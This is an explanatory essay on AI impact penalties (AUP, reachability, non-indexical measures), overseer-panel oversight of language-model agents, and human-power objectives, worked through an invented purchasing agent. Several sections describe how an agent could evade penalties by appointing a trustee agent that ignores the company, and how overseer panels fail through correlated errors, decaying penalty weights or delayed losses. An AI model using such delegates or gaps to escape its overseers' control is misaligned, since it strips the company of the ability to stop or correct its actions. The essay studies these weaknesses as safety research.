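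With AI systems, the delegate can be software that the other side inspects. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of an AI that makes a credible commitment by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. The Center also warns that two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource before either can verify what the other has done. Schelling described the same danger for people who bargain by mail, when each offer becomes binding once signed but the other side learns of it only when it arrives.

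### A trustee that ignores the company

Consider again the purchasing agent that can buy a standard part, a custom part or nothing. Suppose the company can place or stop any order at its bank, even with the AI switched off, so it can bring about all three outcomes itself. The AI now transfers the money and the authority to buy to a trustee, a second AI agent that obeys the first but not the company. The trustee will order the custom part in five steps unless the AI tells it otherwise. (The trustee is another invented example.)

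The AI can still direct the trustee to any of the three outcomes, so each of its auxiliary totals stays at 1 and AUP's one-step penalty is 0. The undiscounted RR penalty is also 0 if the AI can dismiss the trustee and take the money back. But if the company switches the AI off, the company gets the custom part whether or not it wants it, so the number of outcomes the company can bring about by itself has fallen from three to one. Using the company's totals in the AUP formula instead of the AI's gives a penalty of 2/3.

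AUP may register a little of this. If there was a 5% chance that the company would have overridden the AI, losing the override raises each of the AI's totals from 0.95 to 1, for a penalty of about 0.05. The company can still order the AI to redirect the trustee, but this works only while the AI is on and obedient. The company had its own access to the bank so that it wouldn't have to depend on the AI.

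This trustee binds the company but not the AI. It would satisfy a supplier that has inspected the AI and trusts it, but worries that the company will intervene. A supplier that also doubts the AI would want a trustee that ignores both the company and the AI. With that trustee, the AI loses two of its three outcomes, and AUP gives a penalty of 2/3, the same as for signing the contract.

The trustee might not question its role, either. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents can already authorise or create other agents, and an agent that receives a request tends to assume that someone has approved it.

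### Whose abilities the formulas measure

The formulas don't cover the trustee because they are indexical, meaning they refer specifically to the AI itself. For this AI, the trustee is just another way to reach the same outcomes.

*Subagents and impact measures*, which gives the results of Armstrong's series of posts on delegates, reports that a delegate lets an agent gain more power than an indexical penalty would allow, but doesn't let it become weaker than the penalty would allow. Armstrong considers this worse for AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, than for RR, which is meant to make sure the agent keeps enough of it. A reply to the post notes that the two measures formally have the same problem with excess power, which matters less for RR only because RR is meant to keep power high.

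Naiff and Goel point out that the delegate need not be an AI, since an agent could persuade a person to do the same job. They also doubt that RR escapes the problem, because a sufficiently powerful agent can take drastic actions and still keep its ability to reach other states. But they note that a delegate bypasses the penalty only if it is outside the agent's control when it begins to act. If the trustee had access to credit that the AI lacked, and spent it as the AI ordered, an absolute penalty would count this as a gain in the AI's own ability.

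### Comparing facts about the world

A non-indexical measure looks at what happens, whoever causes it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose one that they call "twenty billion questions". The designer chooses millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then estimates how likely each combination of answers is if someone switched it on ($X$) and if nobody ever did ($\neg X$). One version of the penalty is the largest difference:

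$$d = \max_v \left| P(v \mid X) - P(v \mid \neg X) \right|$$

where $v$ is a combination of answers. The facts don't have to be important or precisely defined. There only have to be so many that the AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

Suppose that without the AI, an employee would have bought the custom part with probability 30%, the standard part with probability 60% and nothing with probability 10%. If the list records only which part the company ends up with, the penalty for getting the custom part is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, whether the AI or the trustee buys it. If the list also records whether the bank lets the company stop the payment, the penalty for using the trustee rises to 1, because without the AI, the company would never have ended up with both the custom part and a payment it couldn't stop. The penalty for an ordinary purchase stays at 0.7.

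The baseline still matters. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that with the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, an AI can avoid even this measure's penalty by delegating. The AI is idle by the time the trustee buys the part, so the purchase also happens in the baseline and isn't penalized. To penalize it, the measure has to compare against a world in which the AI never acted, although that baseline can encourage an agent to undo its own work.

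The measure also makes an AI extremely cautious, because it penalises every predictable change, including the purchase that the company asked for. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, and that this could affect economic policy or AI development. There may then be no penalty weight that is both safe and useful, since the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact. Choosing which facts to measure is also difficult. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that slightly disturbs the Earth's motion and can predict large changes in the planets' orbits a billion years later. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

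Armstrong and Levinstein suggest excluding the AI's intended output from the penalty. For the purchase, this means comparing only worlds where the company gets the custom part. An employee who wanted that part would also have had to sign the supplier's contract, so the AI's signature changes nothing and its penalty is 0. The penalty for the trustee is still 1, because an employee would have left the company in control of the payment. Of the measures considered so far, this comes closest to allowing the normal commitment and blocking the dangerous one.

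But it works only if someone puts the bank's record on the list and the intended result is reasonably likely without the AI. It also doesn't protect against the excluded result. If the custom part is the wrong part, the penalty for buying it is still 0.

### Counting what the delegate does

Krakovna replied to Armstrong by suggesting that AUP be kept but with different auxiliary rewards. In Armstrong's example, the auxiliary reward counted only the agent's own pressing of a red button, and the delegate never went near the button. Krakovna suggested rewarding an outcome regardless of who achieves it, and choosing the rewards so that any delegate would achieve at least one rewarded outcome. With inaction rollouts, the penalty would then reflect the delegate's actions while the agent itself did nothing. Krakovna added that without rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses all delayed effects, not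 just those caused by delegates.

With this repair, the penalty counts the trustee's purchase. The three auxiliary rewards already depend only on which outcome occurs. In the rollout, the AI does nothing and the trustee orders the custom part at the fifth step, which rules out the other two outcomes. With a discount of 0.9, the total reward for each of those two outcomes falls by $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, which gives a scaled penalty of 0.39. If the rewards counted only orders that the AI placed itself, and it could still place them after the trustee's order, the penalty would be 0.

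Armstrong answered that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the delegate. A limit on the power to increase a reward then becomes a limit on what the delegate actually does, or, as Armstrong put it, "Roughly, attainable utility becomes twenty billion questions". In Armstrong's example, the agent may neither press the red button nor gain the ability to teleport, but the delegate only has to avoid pressing the button and can learn to teleport without a penalty.

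Suppose the trustee is told to hold the money and wait for the AI's orders. Nothing happens in the rollout, because an idle AI gives no orders. But the company can't get either part if it switches off the AI, so it again has one possible outcome instead of three.

| Penalty | Trustee buys in five steps | Trustee waits for orders |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, one step ahead | 0 | 0 |
| AUP with inaction rollouts | 0.39 | 0 |
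| AUP formula with the company's totals | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A trustee that is free to choose its own actions could also gain control of other departments' budgets. If the AI can't direct how the trustee uses them, the AI's own totals don't rise, and if the trustee doesn't spend the money during the rollout, no outcome changes either. But the trustee can take away the company's control long before it buys anything. This weakens Krakovna's argument that the problem is limited because an agent could avoid the penalty only by using delegates that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards.

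### Does the penalty have to recognise a delegate?

Krakovna also proposed a more general auxiliary reward, given for being in any state except the one before the agent created the delegate. An idle agent without a delegate stays in that state, whereas a delegate puts the world in a different state at least once, so creating the delegate is penalized.

Armstrong objected that this requires a general way to identify delegates, which is an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to identify the starting state and doesn't have to distinguish between the other states.

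Krakovna seems to be right about that, but the reward does little to distinguish appointing the trustee from other actions. An AI still in the starting state can leave it on the next step, so it loses only one step of reward by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.996, the scaled penalty for appointing the trustee is about 0.004, the same as when model-free AUP disabled the off-switch. Asking a supplier for a quotation would have the same penalty if it also took the world out of its starting state.

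The penalty would be much larger if the reward counted only what happens while the AI stays idle. The total would then be 0 without the trustee and 250 with it. But this measure is non-indexical and would penalise the request for a quotation just as heavily. To treat the two differently, the designer needs a way to describe what distinguishes the trustee, such as the company's loss of control over the payment. This requires knowing which changes matter, though not defining a delegate.

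Armstrong also objected that penalising the creation of a delegate is not enough if every other useful action carries a larger penalty. Designers want the agent to do something, so they will choose a weight that permits some actions, and creating a delegate might be among the least penalised. Once the delegate exists, the agent can do nothing and incur no further penalty, while the delegate controls the auxiliary rewards very precisely. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters, and attributed part of the advantage of creating a delegate to the winding-road problem, in which rollouts repeatedly penalise an agent for steering.

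In the deposit example, an AI that lodged a deposit and delivered the goods itself incurred a penalty of 0.59 for the deposit and, under AUP, a further penalty for the delivery. Both penalties disappear if the AI first gives the goods to a trustee with orders to deliver them on time. The trustee acts during the rollout even though the AI doesn't, so the deposit is safe and lodging it has no penalty. The delivery has none either, because the AI is doing nothing when it happens.

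Here the delegate removes the excess penalty on a harmless promise. But the AI would reduce its penalty by the same amount with a trustee that refused the company's orders, so the penalty gives it no reason to prefer one that obeyed. When another commenter noted that the argument assumes an agent benefits from building a delegate, Armstrong replied that the penalty is a hindrance, so spending a few turns removing it should generally be worthwhile.

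### Rules for appointing delegates

Designers can also regulate delegation directly. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) warns that delegation can widen authority unless explicit rules carry restrictions over to the new agent, and proposes narrowing the tools, budget and memory that a sub-agent receives. These limits would stop the trustee from acquiring other departments' budgets, but the company would keep control over the purchase only if the rules also carried over its right to stop the purchase.

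*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines a rule of this kind with a different form of AUP. Its penalty is the average change in the expected values of certain facts, such as whether the off-switch works, rather than in what the agent could achieve. A designer could add "the company can stop this purchase" to these facts. If there were thirty facts and the trustee changed only this one, from 1 to 0, the penalty would be 1/30. That is small, but the framework ranks low impact above task reward and sets their weights far enough apart that the reward for the purchase shouldn't outweigh this penalty.

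The framework also treats creating a sub-agent as a separate action, and every sub-agent inherits its creator's safety values, including waiting for human approval before acting. If the AI created the trustee as a sub-agent, the trustee would have to wait for the company's approval. The company could refuse, which would leave the supplier with no more assurance than before.

The AI might instead engage a trustee that already exists, such as a law firm or another company's agent, which inherits nothing. The company would then have to check the trustee from outside. The same paper proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the safety rules, because such a program could also determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which is known to be impossible. But the check becomes feasible if it covers only a limited number of steps. A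 software trustee that completes one purchase in five steps and then gives up its authority might pass such a check, while one with an open-ended mandate could not be guaranteed to follow the rules for as long as it operates.

This kind of check would still reject a trustee that ignores the company if obedience to the company is one of the rules. For the supplier's purposes, the rule would have to apply before the trustee's instructions became binding. The company could read and approve the instructions, and only then give up its right to interfere.

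## Contract approval by a panel of automated overseers

A company whose agent signs many contracts may not have time to read each one before it becomes binding, so it might have other AI models read them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, May 2026) adapts AUP to agents built on language models. In its setup, several weaker models oversee a stronger agent, and nobody has to work out everything the agent could do later.

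### How the panel restrains the agent

At each step, the agent has a short list of possible actions and gives each one a utility score $U(s,a)$. One action on the list, $a_0$, is a cautious default such as deferring the decision. Each of the $N$ overseers then gives every action a score $q_i(s,a)$, and the penalty adds up how far these scores are from the scores for the default:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

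This is AUP's penalty with the overseers' scores in place of the auxiliary totals $Q_i$ and no scale term. The agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, choosing the default in a tie. An overseer can be a prompted language model, a simple safety check or anything else that produces a number.

In AUP, the designer chooses a fixed penalty weight. Here, the weight changes after every decision:

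$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how badly the decision turned out, $\alpha$ is the average loss the company will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which used it to steer a simulated robot through a crowd, among other tasks. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a full loss raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless decision lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless decisions cancel out one full loss.

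Overman and Bayati prove that in the long run the average loss is at most $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. Over the first $n$ decisions, the total loss is at most $\alpha n$ plus the constant $(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1$, where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight so high that the agent always chooses the default. The proof assumes that the default never causes a loss and that every other action has some penalty.

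### The text-game experiment

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step, the agent reads part of a story and chooses from about five actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games and scored each action from 0 to 10 for its value in the game. The five overseers were instances of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, with separate instructions to look for problems with harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In further calls, Sonnet counted each action's ethical violations in 13 categories.

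These games have no action for doing nothing, so the default was whichever action had the fewest violations. The loss was the number of violations above that minimum, so the agent incurred no loss for choosing the default. The weight started at 0 and $\eta$ was 0.1. The results below are averages over ten runs of 100 decisions.

| Agent | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
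|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Panel, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Panel, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Panel, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target reduced violations by about two fifths without reducing reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, it reduced violations by three fifths, but the agent also lost a fifth of its reward. Violations slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games, probably because the fixed allowance still matters over only 100 decisions. Judging by how high the weight rose in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the guarantee alone would have allowed an average loss of at least 13% there, so the method did much better than guaranteed. However, Sonnet both played the games and counted the violations, so any violation it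 consistently overlooked would be missing from the results.

### What an overseer can read in a contract

Overman and Bayati did not test a case in which the proposed action is signing a binding contract. The contract examples that follow are invented, and the problems they raise come from applying the paper's published formulas, not from its findings.

RR gives a fair contract and a ruinous one the same penalty if they make the same states unreachable. An overseer can read the price, the duration and the cancellation clause. It has no reason to object more strongly because the supplier stocks twenty standard parts instead of one, and it can distinguish a clause about leaving a bankrupt supplier from a threat to leave over a price rise. Its score also doesn't have to depend on what the agent can do, so it could object to the trustee that ignores the company, a case AUP's one-step penalty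 missed.

Each overseer has to be told what to look for, whereas attainable utility preservation (AUP) worked with random auxiliary rewards. None of the five overseers in the text games was assigned to check whether people could still reverse a decision.

Overseers may also miss things they were told to look for. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts and found that four models of the time often missed the subtle ones. Newer models still have gaps, as shown by a Japanese test described in *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), in which a model reads a clause from the other side and lists the risks to its client. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48% of the points on checklists drawn from official commentary, and a much smaller model trained on Japanese law covered about half as many. The checklists emphasise specialised matters such as stock-market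 listings, so missing a point isn't necessarily a basic mistake. But the small model is closer to the cheap overseers the method is designed for.

Adding overseers helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer. The five overseers in the text games were all the same model, although their different instructions may have made their errors overlap less.

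If most of the panel misses a bad clause, the penalty is small, so the weight has to be very high to stop the agent from signing. Suppose signing is worth 0.5 more to the agent than deferring. If the penalty $\Delta$ is 2, a weight of 0.25 is enough. If only one overseer notices the problem and changes its score by 0.1, the weight has to be 5. Starting from 0, the weight would reach 5 only after 53 full losses, and by then it would block almost everything else too.

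### Approval raises the penalty

The penalty uses absolute differences, so both approval and disapproval increase it. An overseer that scores signing at 0.9 and deferring at 0.5 adds 0.4 to the penalty, as does one that scores signing at 0.1 and deferring at 0.5. The table shows the effect on three contracts when all five overseers agree, deferring scores 0.5 and the weight is 0.3.

| Contract | Utility gain over deferring | Each overseer's score | Penalty $\Delta$ | Net gain from signing | Net gain if only disapproval counts |
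|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Mediocre | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The agent signs the mediocre contract and turns down the good one, which the whole panel recommends. This was probably less of a problem in the text games, where the default was the least harmful action and the overseers had little reason to prefer anything else. Deferring isn't as good a default for contracts, since a company that always defers never buys anything.

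The obvious repair is to count only scores lower than the default's. The proof still works if at least one overseer scores every harmful contract below deferring by some minimum margin. However, a supplier might word a ruinous contract so that all five overseers give it 0.9. The repaired penalty would then be 0 at any weight, while the original would still be 2. Absolute differences therefore give some protection when a counterparty has fooled the overseers, much as counting gains stopped the robot in Correction from disabling its off-switch.

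### Fifty losses in a thousand decisions

A 5% target allows about 50 full losses in 1,000 decisions. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1 and the weight starts at 0, the fixed allowance adds 11 more. The guarantee is the same whichever decisions these are, so they could include both a late reply to a customer and a thirty-year lease the company can't afford.

Grading the losses by severity doesn't solve this. If the lease counts as 1 and the late reply as 0.01, a total of 50 still allows fifty such leases. A stricter target doesn't solve it either, because $\alpha = 0.001$ allows only one loss in 1,000 decisions but leaves the allowance of 11 in place. To rule out losses, the designer would have to set $\alpha$ to 0 and start with a weight that already blocks every harmful contract. If nobody knows that weight, the only safe choice is one so high that the agent always defers.

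The weight also falls while nothing goes wrong. Suppose it is 0.4 after a recent loss, and a supplier offers the bad contract from the table. The agent won't sign as long as the weight is at least 0.25. After 31 harmless decisions, such as answering routine emails, the weight is 0.245 and the agent signs, even though the overseers object as strongly as before. After 80 harmless decisions the weight is 0 and the overseers have no influence. The general algorithm lets the weight fall below 0, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for departing from the default, though Overman and Bayati add a floor at 0 in another experiment.

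They acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain why an average is the wrong target for irreparable mistakes. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. If each of 1,000 decisions has a 0.1% chance of ruining the company, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that one can add up irreversible damage instead of multiplying probabilities, but then the total has to shrink towards zero, not just the average.

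Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They show that, in general, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided it. The agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, provided the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one case also applies to similar ones. An agent might therefore sign familiar contracts alone and ask a person about unusual ones. But one added "not" can reverse the meaning of a clause, so advice about one contract may be wrong for another that looks almost identical.

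### A loss that appears years later

The weight goes up only after someone observes a loss, and a bad contract may look harmless for years. Overman and Bayati show that if every loss appears within $D$ decisions, the fixed allowance grows by $D$. This matters little for mistakes discovered within a day. But suppose an agent makes ten decisions on each of 250 working days a year, and the harm from a lease appears after three years. Then $D$ is 7,500. For the first three years, the bound on the average loss is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. After thirty years, it is still about 15% instead of 5%.

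Some losses may never reach the controller. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, study a similar rule for a system that can track only a few pending outcomes at once. They treat a delay that lasts beyond the end of the run as no feedback. The controller would likewise get no feedback if the company replaced its agent before the lease went wrong.

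The company could instead ask a lawyer to estimate the loss soon after signing. Random errors in these estimates average out, but if the lawyer always underestimates the loss by 0.1, the long-run limit rises from 5% to 15%. The estimate would also be more useful before the agent signs.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a system that estimates, before each action, the loss likely to remain after any recovery. The system charges that loss to a fixed budget and blocks the action if the total would exceed the budget. A signed long-term contract can use up far more of the budget than a cancelled draft order. In a simulation, fifty purchasing agents all reacted to the same price alert, with a loss limit of $250,000. With a circuit breaker that stopped the agents once it observed losses at the limit, losses reached 1.03 times the limit if it observed them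 immediately and 2.2 times if it observed them 50 time steps late. The budget kept losses to about half the limit. But when the charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a similar test to each step of an agent's work. If the estimated risk of a very bad outcome exceeds the remaining risk budget, the system rejects the step and the agent has to choose another. Either approach could stop the agent from signing a ruinous lease, but only if somebody can estimate the loss well enough.

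### When deferring causes the loss

The panel's guarantee also depends on having a harmless default. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that a safe option doesn't always exist, and finding one takes knowledge of the field. Deferring is usually harmless before the agent signs, but once a contract is in force, doing nothing may breach it, as with the deposit. Under the adjustment rule, a breach then raises the weight, which makes the agent more likely to defer, and deferring causes the next breach. If every deferral is a full loss, an agent that reaches the point of always deferring will never stop, and its average loss will approach 100%.

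In the text games, the default was the least harmful available action, which avoided this. Once a contract is in force, that action would usually be to perform it. But violations also counted only when they exceeded those of the least harmful action. Under that rule, if a contract leaves the company with only bad options, the agent causes no further loss by picking the least bad one. The weight would therefore rise in response to the contract only if somebody had recorded a loss for signing it.

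## A robot that makes binding promises because it maximises human power

RR and AUP measure what the agent can do. A measure of what people can do might give the agent a reason to make promises, because a promise can give people more options than it takes from the agent.

### Rewarding an agent for what others can do

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add the prospects of others to an agent's own reward. In their simplest setting, the agent finishes its task and others then act in the world it leaves behind. If its last action leads to a final state $s'$, its reward for that action is

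$$r_{value}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

At every earlier step the agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$, its own weighted reward. Each $V$ is a value function, which gives the total reward someone could expect to collect from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability of that value function. The agent doesn't need to know who the others are, but somebody must supply the list of value functions and their probabilities. The two weights, which the paper calls caring coefficients, determine how much the agent values others compared with itself.

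The main experiments use a grid world where agents collect wood and a hammer, make a box in a locked factory that has only one key, and then leave. In one version, two agents work at the same time. The second follows a fixed routine, and the first receives a share of the second's reward at each step.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
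|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but spares the second agent a loss of 90, so even a small weight is enough. A measure of the first agent's own abilities would not include the second agent's benefit.

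Rewarding help avoids an objection that Rohin Shah raised in 2018, when TurnTrout first proposed AUP. TurnTrout had considered defining impact as a change in what people can attain, and chose the agent's own abilities as a proxy. Shah agreed that penalising changes in what people can attain would be a bad idea, because the AI would then never help anyone do anything. Suppose a company can buy a standard part or nothing, and an AI makes a custom part available as well. If we put the company's totals into the AUP formula, they rise from 2 to 3, and the AI incurs a penalty of 1/2 for being useful. (Shah suspected that AUP had the same problem, to the extent that an agent's abilities resemble ours.)

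Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a decrease-only version, which replaces $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and the value of the starting state. An agent then loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. In one example, agents enter a room from different sides to play with a doll. Under the original formula, the first agent leaves the doll closer to most of the others, but under the decrease-only version it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would inconvenience one of them.

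Neither version gives an agent much reason to make promises. A promise is useful only if someone changes their plans because of it, and the other agents in these experiments follow routines they learned beforehand.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make human power the AI's whole objective. Their AI, which they call a robot, considers a long list of goals that a person might have and estimates how well the person could attain each of them. It has no task of its own and doesn't try to work out what the person wants.

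Let $C_h(s,g)$ be the probability that person $h$ would attain goal $g$ from state $s$ if they were pursuing it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$, so the formula squares each probability before adding them up. Someone who can choose between $k$ goals and be sure of attaining any of them has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so two sure goals are worth 1 bit. Squaring makes unreliable goals count for less. If the person can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, there are four goals with a probability of 1/2 each. The squares add up to $4 \times 1/4 = 1$, so the person's power is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

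*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops the theory further, describes $C_h$ as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. But $C_h$ depends on what the robot will actually do and on a model of how the person behaves, including their mistakes, rather than being a maximum over everything the agent could do. Under $C_h$, the custom part counts only to the extent that the company would get it if it tried, whereas under RR it counted as fully reachable from the start.

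This measure also differs from empowerment, an older measure of how much a person's actions can influence future states, because it defines power in terms of goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, illustrate the difference with an assistant that can either give a person seven switches unrelated to the person's goals or let them attain any of four possible goals. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.7 for the other option. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, although the person could then attain none of the goals.

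### Why the robot makes promises

In the 2025 model, a person can't see what the robot plans to do. The robot assumes that people prepare for the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. If the robot rules out some of its actions, the worst remaining action is usually less bad, so the person can plan better, whatever their goal is.

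They illustrate this with two tasks, A and B, and two buttons. The person wants one of the tasks done, and the robot doesn't know which. The robot can do one immediately, promise which task it will do if the person presses each button, or wait for a button press without saying what the buttons do. The results below are for $\zeta = 2$ and a person who makes no mistakes.

| What the robot does | Chance of A if the person wants A | Chance of B if the person wants B | Power |
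|---|---|---|---|
| Does A immediately | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Responds to the buttons without saying how | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| Promises A for button 1 and B for button 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

A secret plan to respond to the buttons is worse than ignoring the person, because the person can only guess which button to press. The promise is best if the person is competent enough to use it. Someone who gets the right task with probability $p$ has $\log_2(2p^2)$ bits of power, so the robot should make the promise only if $p$ is above about 0.71, and otherwise do A.

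The worst-case assumption can also make promises look more valuable than they are. If people would guess the buttons correctly 95% of the time without a promise, responding to the buttons would give them 0.85 bits, and the promise would add only 0.15. But the robot would calculate that the promise adds a full bit compared with the best alternative, so it might give up flexibility for very little benefit.

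*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* drops this assumption and states a more general result. In its setup, one perfectly rational person interacts with a robot that always takes the action it rates best. At the start, the robot can bind itself to any pure policy, a rule that fixes one action for every state. The person thinks that any action the robot has not ruled out has some chance of happening, and none of the person's possible goals depends on whether the robot makes a promise. The paper's proposition is that, under these conditions, it is weakly optimal for the robot to bind itself to the policy it would have followed anyway, meaning that no alternative is better, although some may be equally good.

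The argument compares two worlds in which the robot behaves identically but has made a promise in only one. If the person acted the same way in both, they would attain each goal equally often. But in the world with the promise, the person knows what the robot will do and can choose a better plan. The promise can therefore raise the person's chances of attaining a goal, but can't lower them.

The proof is less convincing when it compares this promise with other promises, because the policy that is best without a promise is not always the best one to promise. In the two-button example, suppose the person doesn't know what either button does and presses one at random. Without a promise, the robot's best policy is to do A whichever button the person presses. A promise to do that gives the person 0 bits, while a promise to respond to the buttons gives 1 bit.

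Explaining a complicated policy may also be impossible. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot with only a few buttons could sort the person's possible goals into one group per button, and label each button with the policy that best serves its group. A person with an unusual goal would then have to settle for the closest match.

So far, the case for promises comes from this kind of theoretical analysis. Heitzig and Potham's only learning experiment used a small grid world in which a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. Any open square could have been the person's goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can lead to helpful behaviour without a task reward, but the robot could not make commitments in this experiment.

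### Asking for confirmation

A robot that has promised to obey can still act on a mistaken order. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* considers a person who wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ each time the robot asks. The robot promises to act once it has received the same answer $k$ times in a row. If the answers differ, they start again. The person's chance of getting the right result, discounted by $\gamma_h$ for each answer, is

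$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k\, p_k}{1-\gamma_h^k\, q_k}$$

Here $p_k = (1-\epsilon)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ answers are right. The chance that they differ, so that the process starts again, is $q_k = 1 - p_k - \epsilon^k$. With an error rate of 10% and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the results are:

| Answers needed ($k$) | Value of $C$ | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
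| 3 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

The best number is 2, so the robot asks for confirmation once. This reduces the chance of acting on the wrong order from 10% to about 1.2%. Asking again would prevent a few more mistakes, but the harm from the delay would outweigh that benefit. The margin is small, and Heitzig and Potham got 3 in their earlier version, which did not discount the final round of answers.

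The calculation assumes that the robot cares only about the person's power at that moment. A robot that also values their later power has a reason to keep asking, because the person keeps the choice until something irreversible happens. The promise to act after $k$ matching answers therefore also protects the person against a robot that never stops asking.

### What the contract does to the company's power

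Measuring the company's power changes how we assess the purchasing agent's contract. Neither of Heitzig and Potham's papers applies the formula to a contract with an outside supplier, so the following figures extend the invented example. The company has three possible goals: the standard part, the custom part or no purchase. The supplier still won't make the custom part unless the AI signs a contract it can't cancel.

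| What the AI binds itself to do | Goals the company can attain | Company's power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it never signs a contract | Standard part, no purchase | $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit |
| Buy the custom part | Custom part | $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits |
| Carry out whichever choice the company names | All three | $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits |

Unlike RR and AUP, this measure gives the agent credit for making the custom part available, but only if the company makes the choice. Compared with an AI that never signs, one that signs on its own initiative reduces the company's power by one bit, while one that promises to sign if the company tells it to increases that power by 0.58 bits.

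The AI's promise to obey is made to the company, while the contract is with the supplier. If the company orders the custom part, the AI signs the contract and the company's power drops to 0. Buying the standard part would also reduce it to 0, because every outcome in this example is final. An AI that valued the company's later power might therefore stall whichever part the company ordered, and the company would never get it. Promising in advance to obey prevents the AI from stalling.

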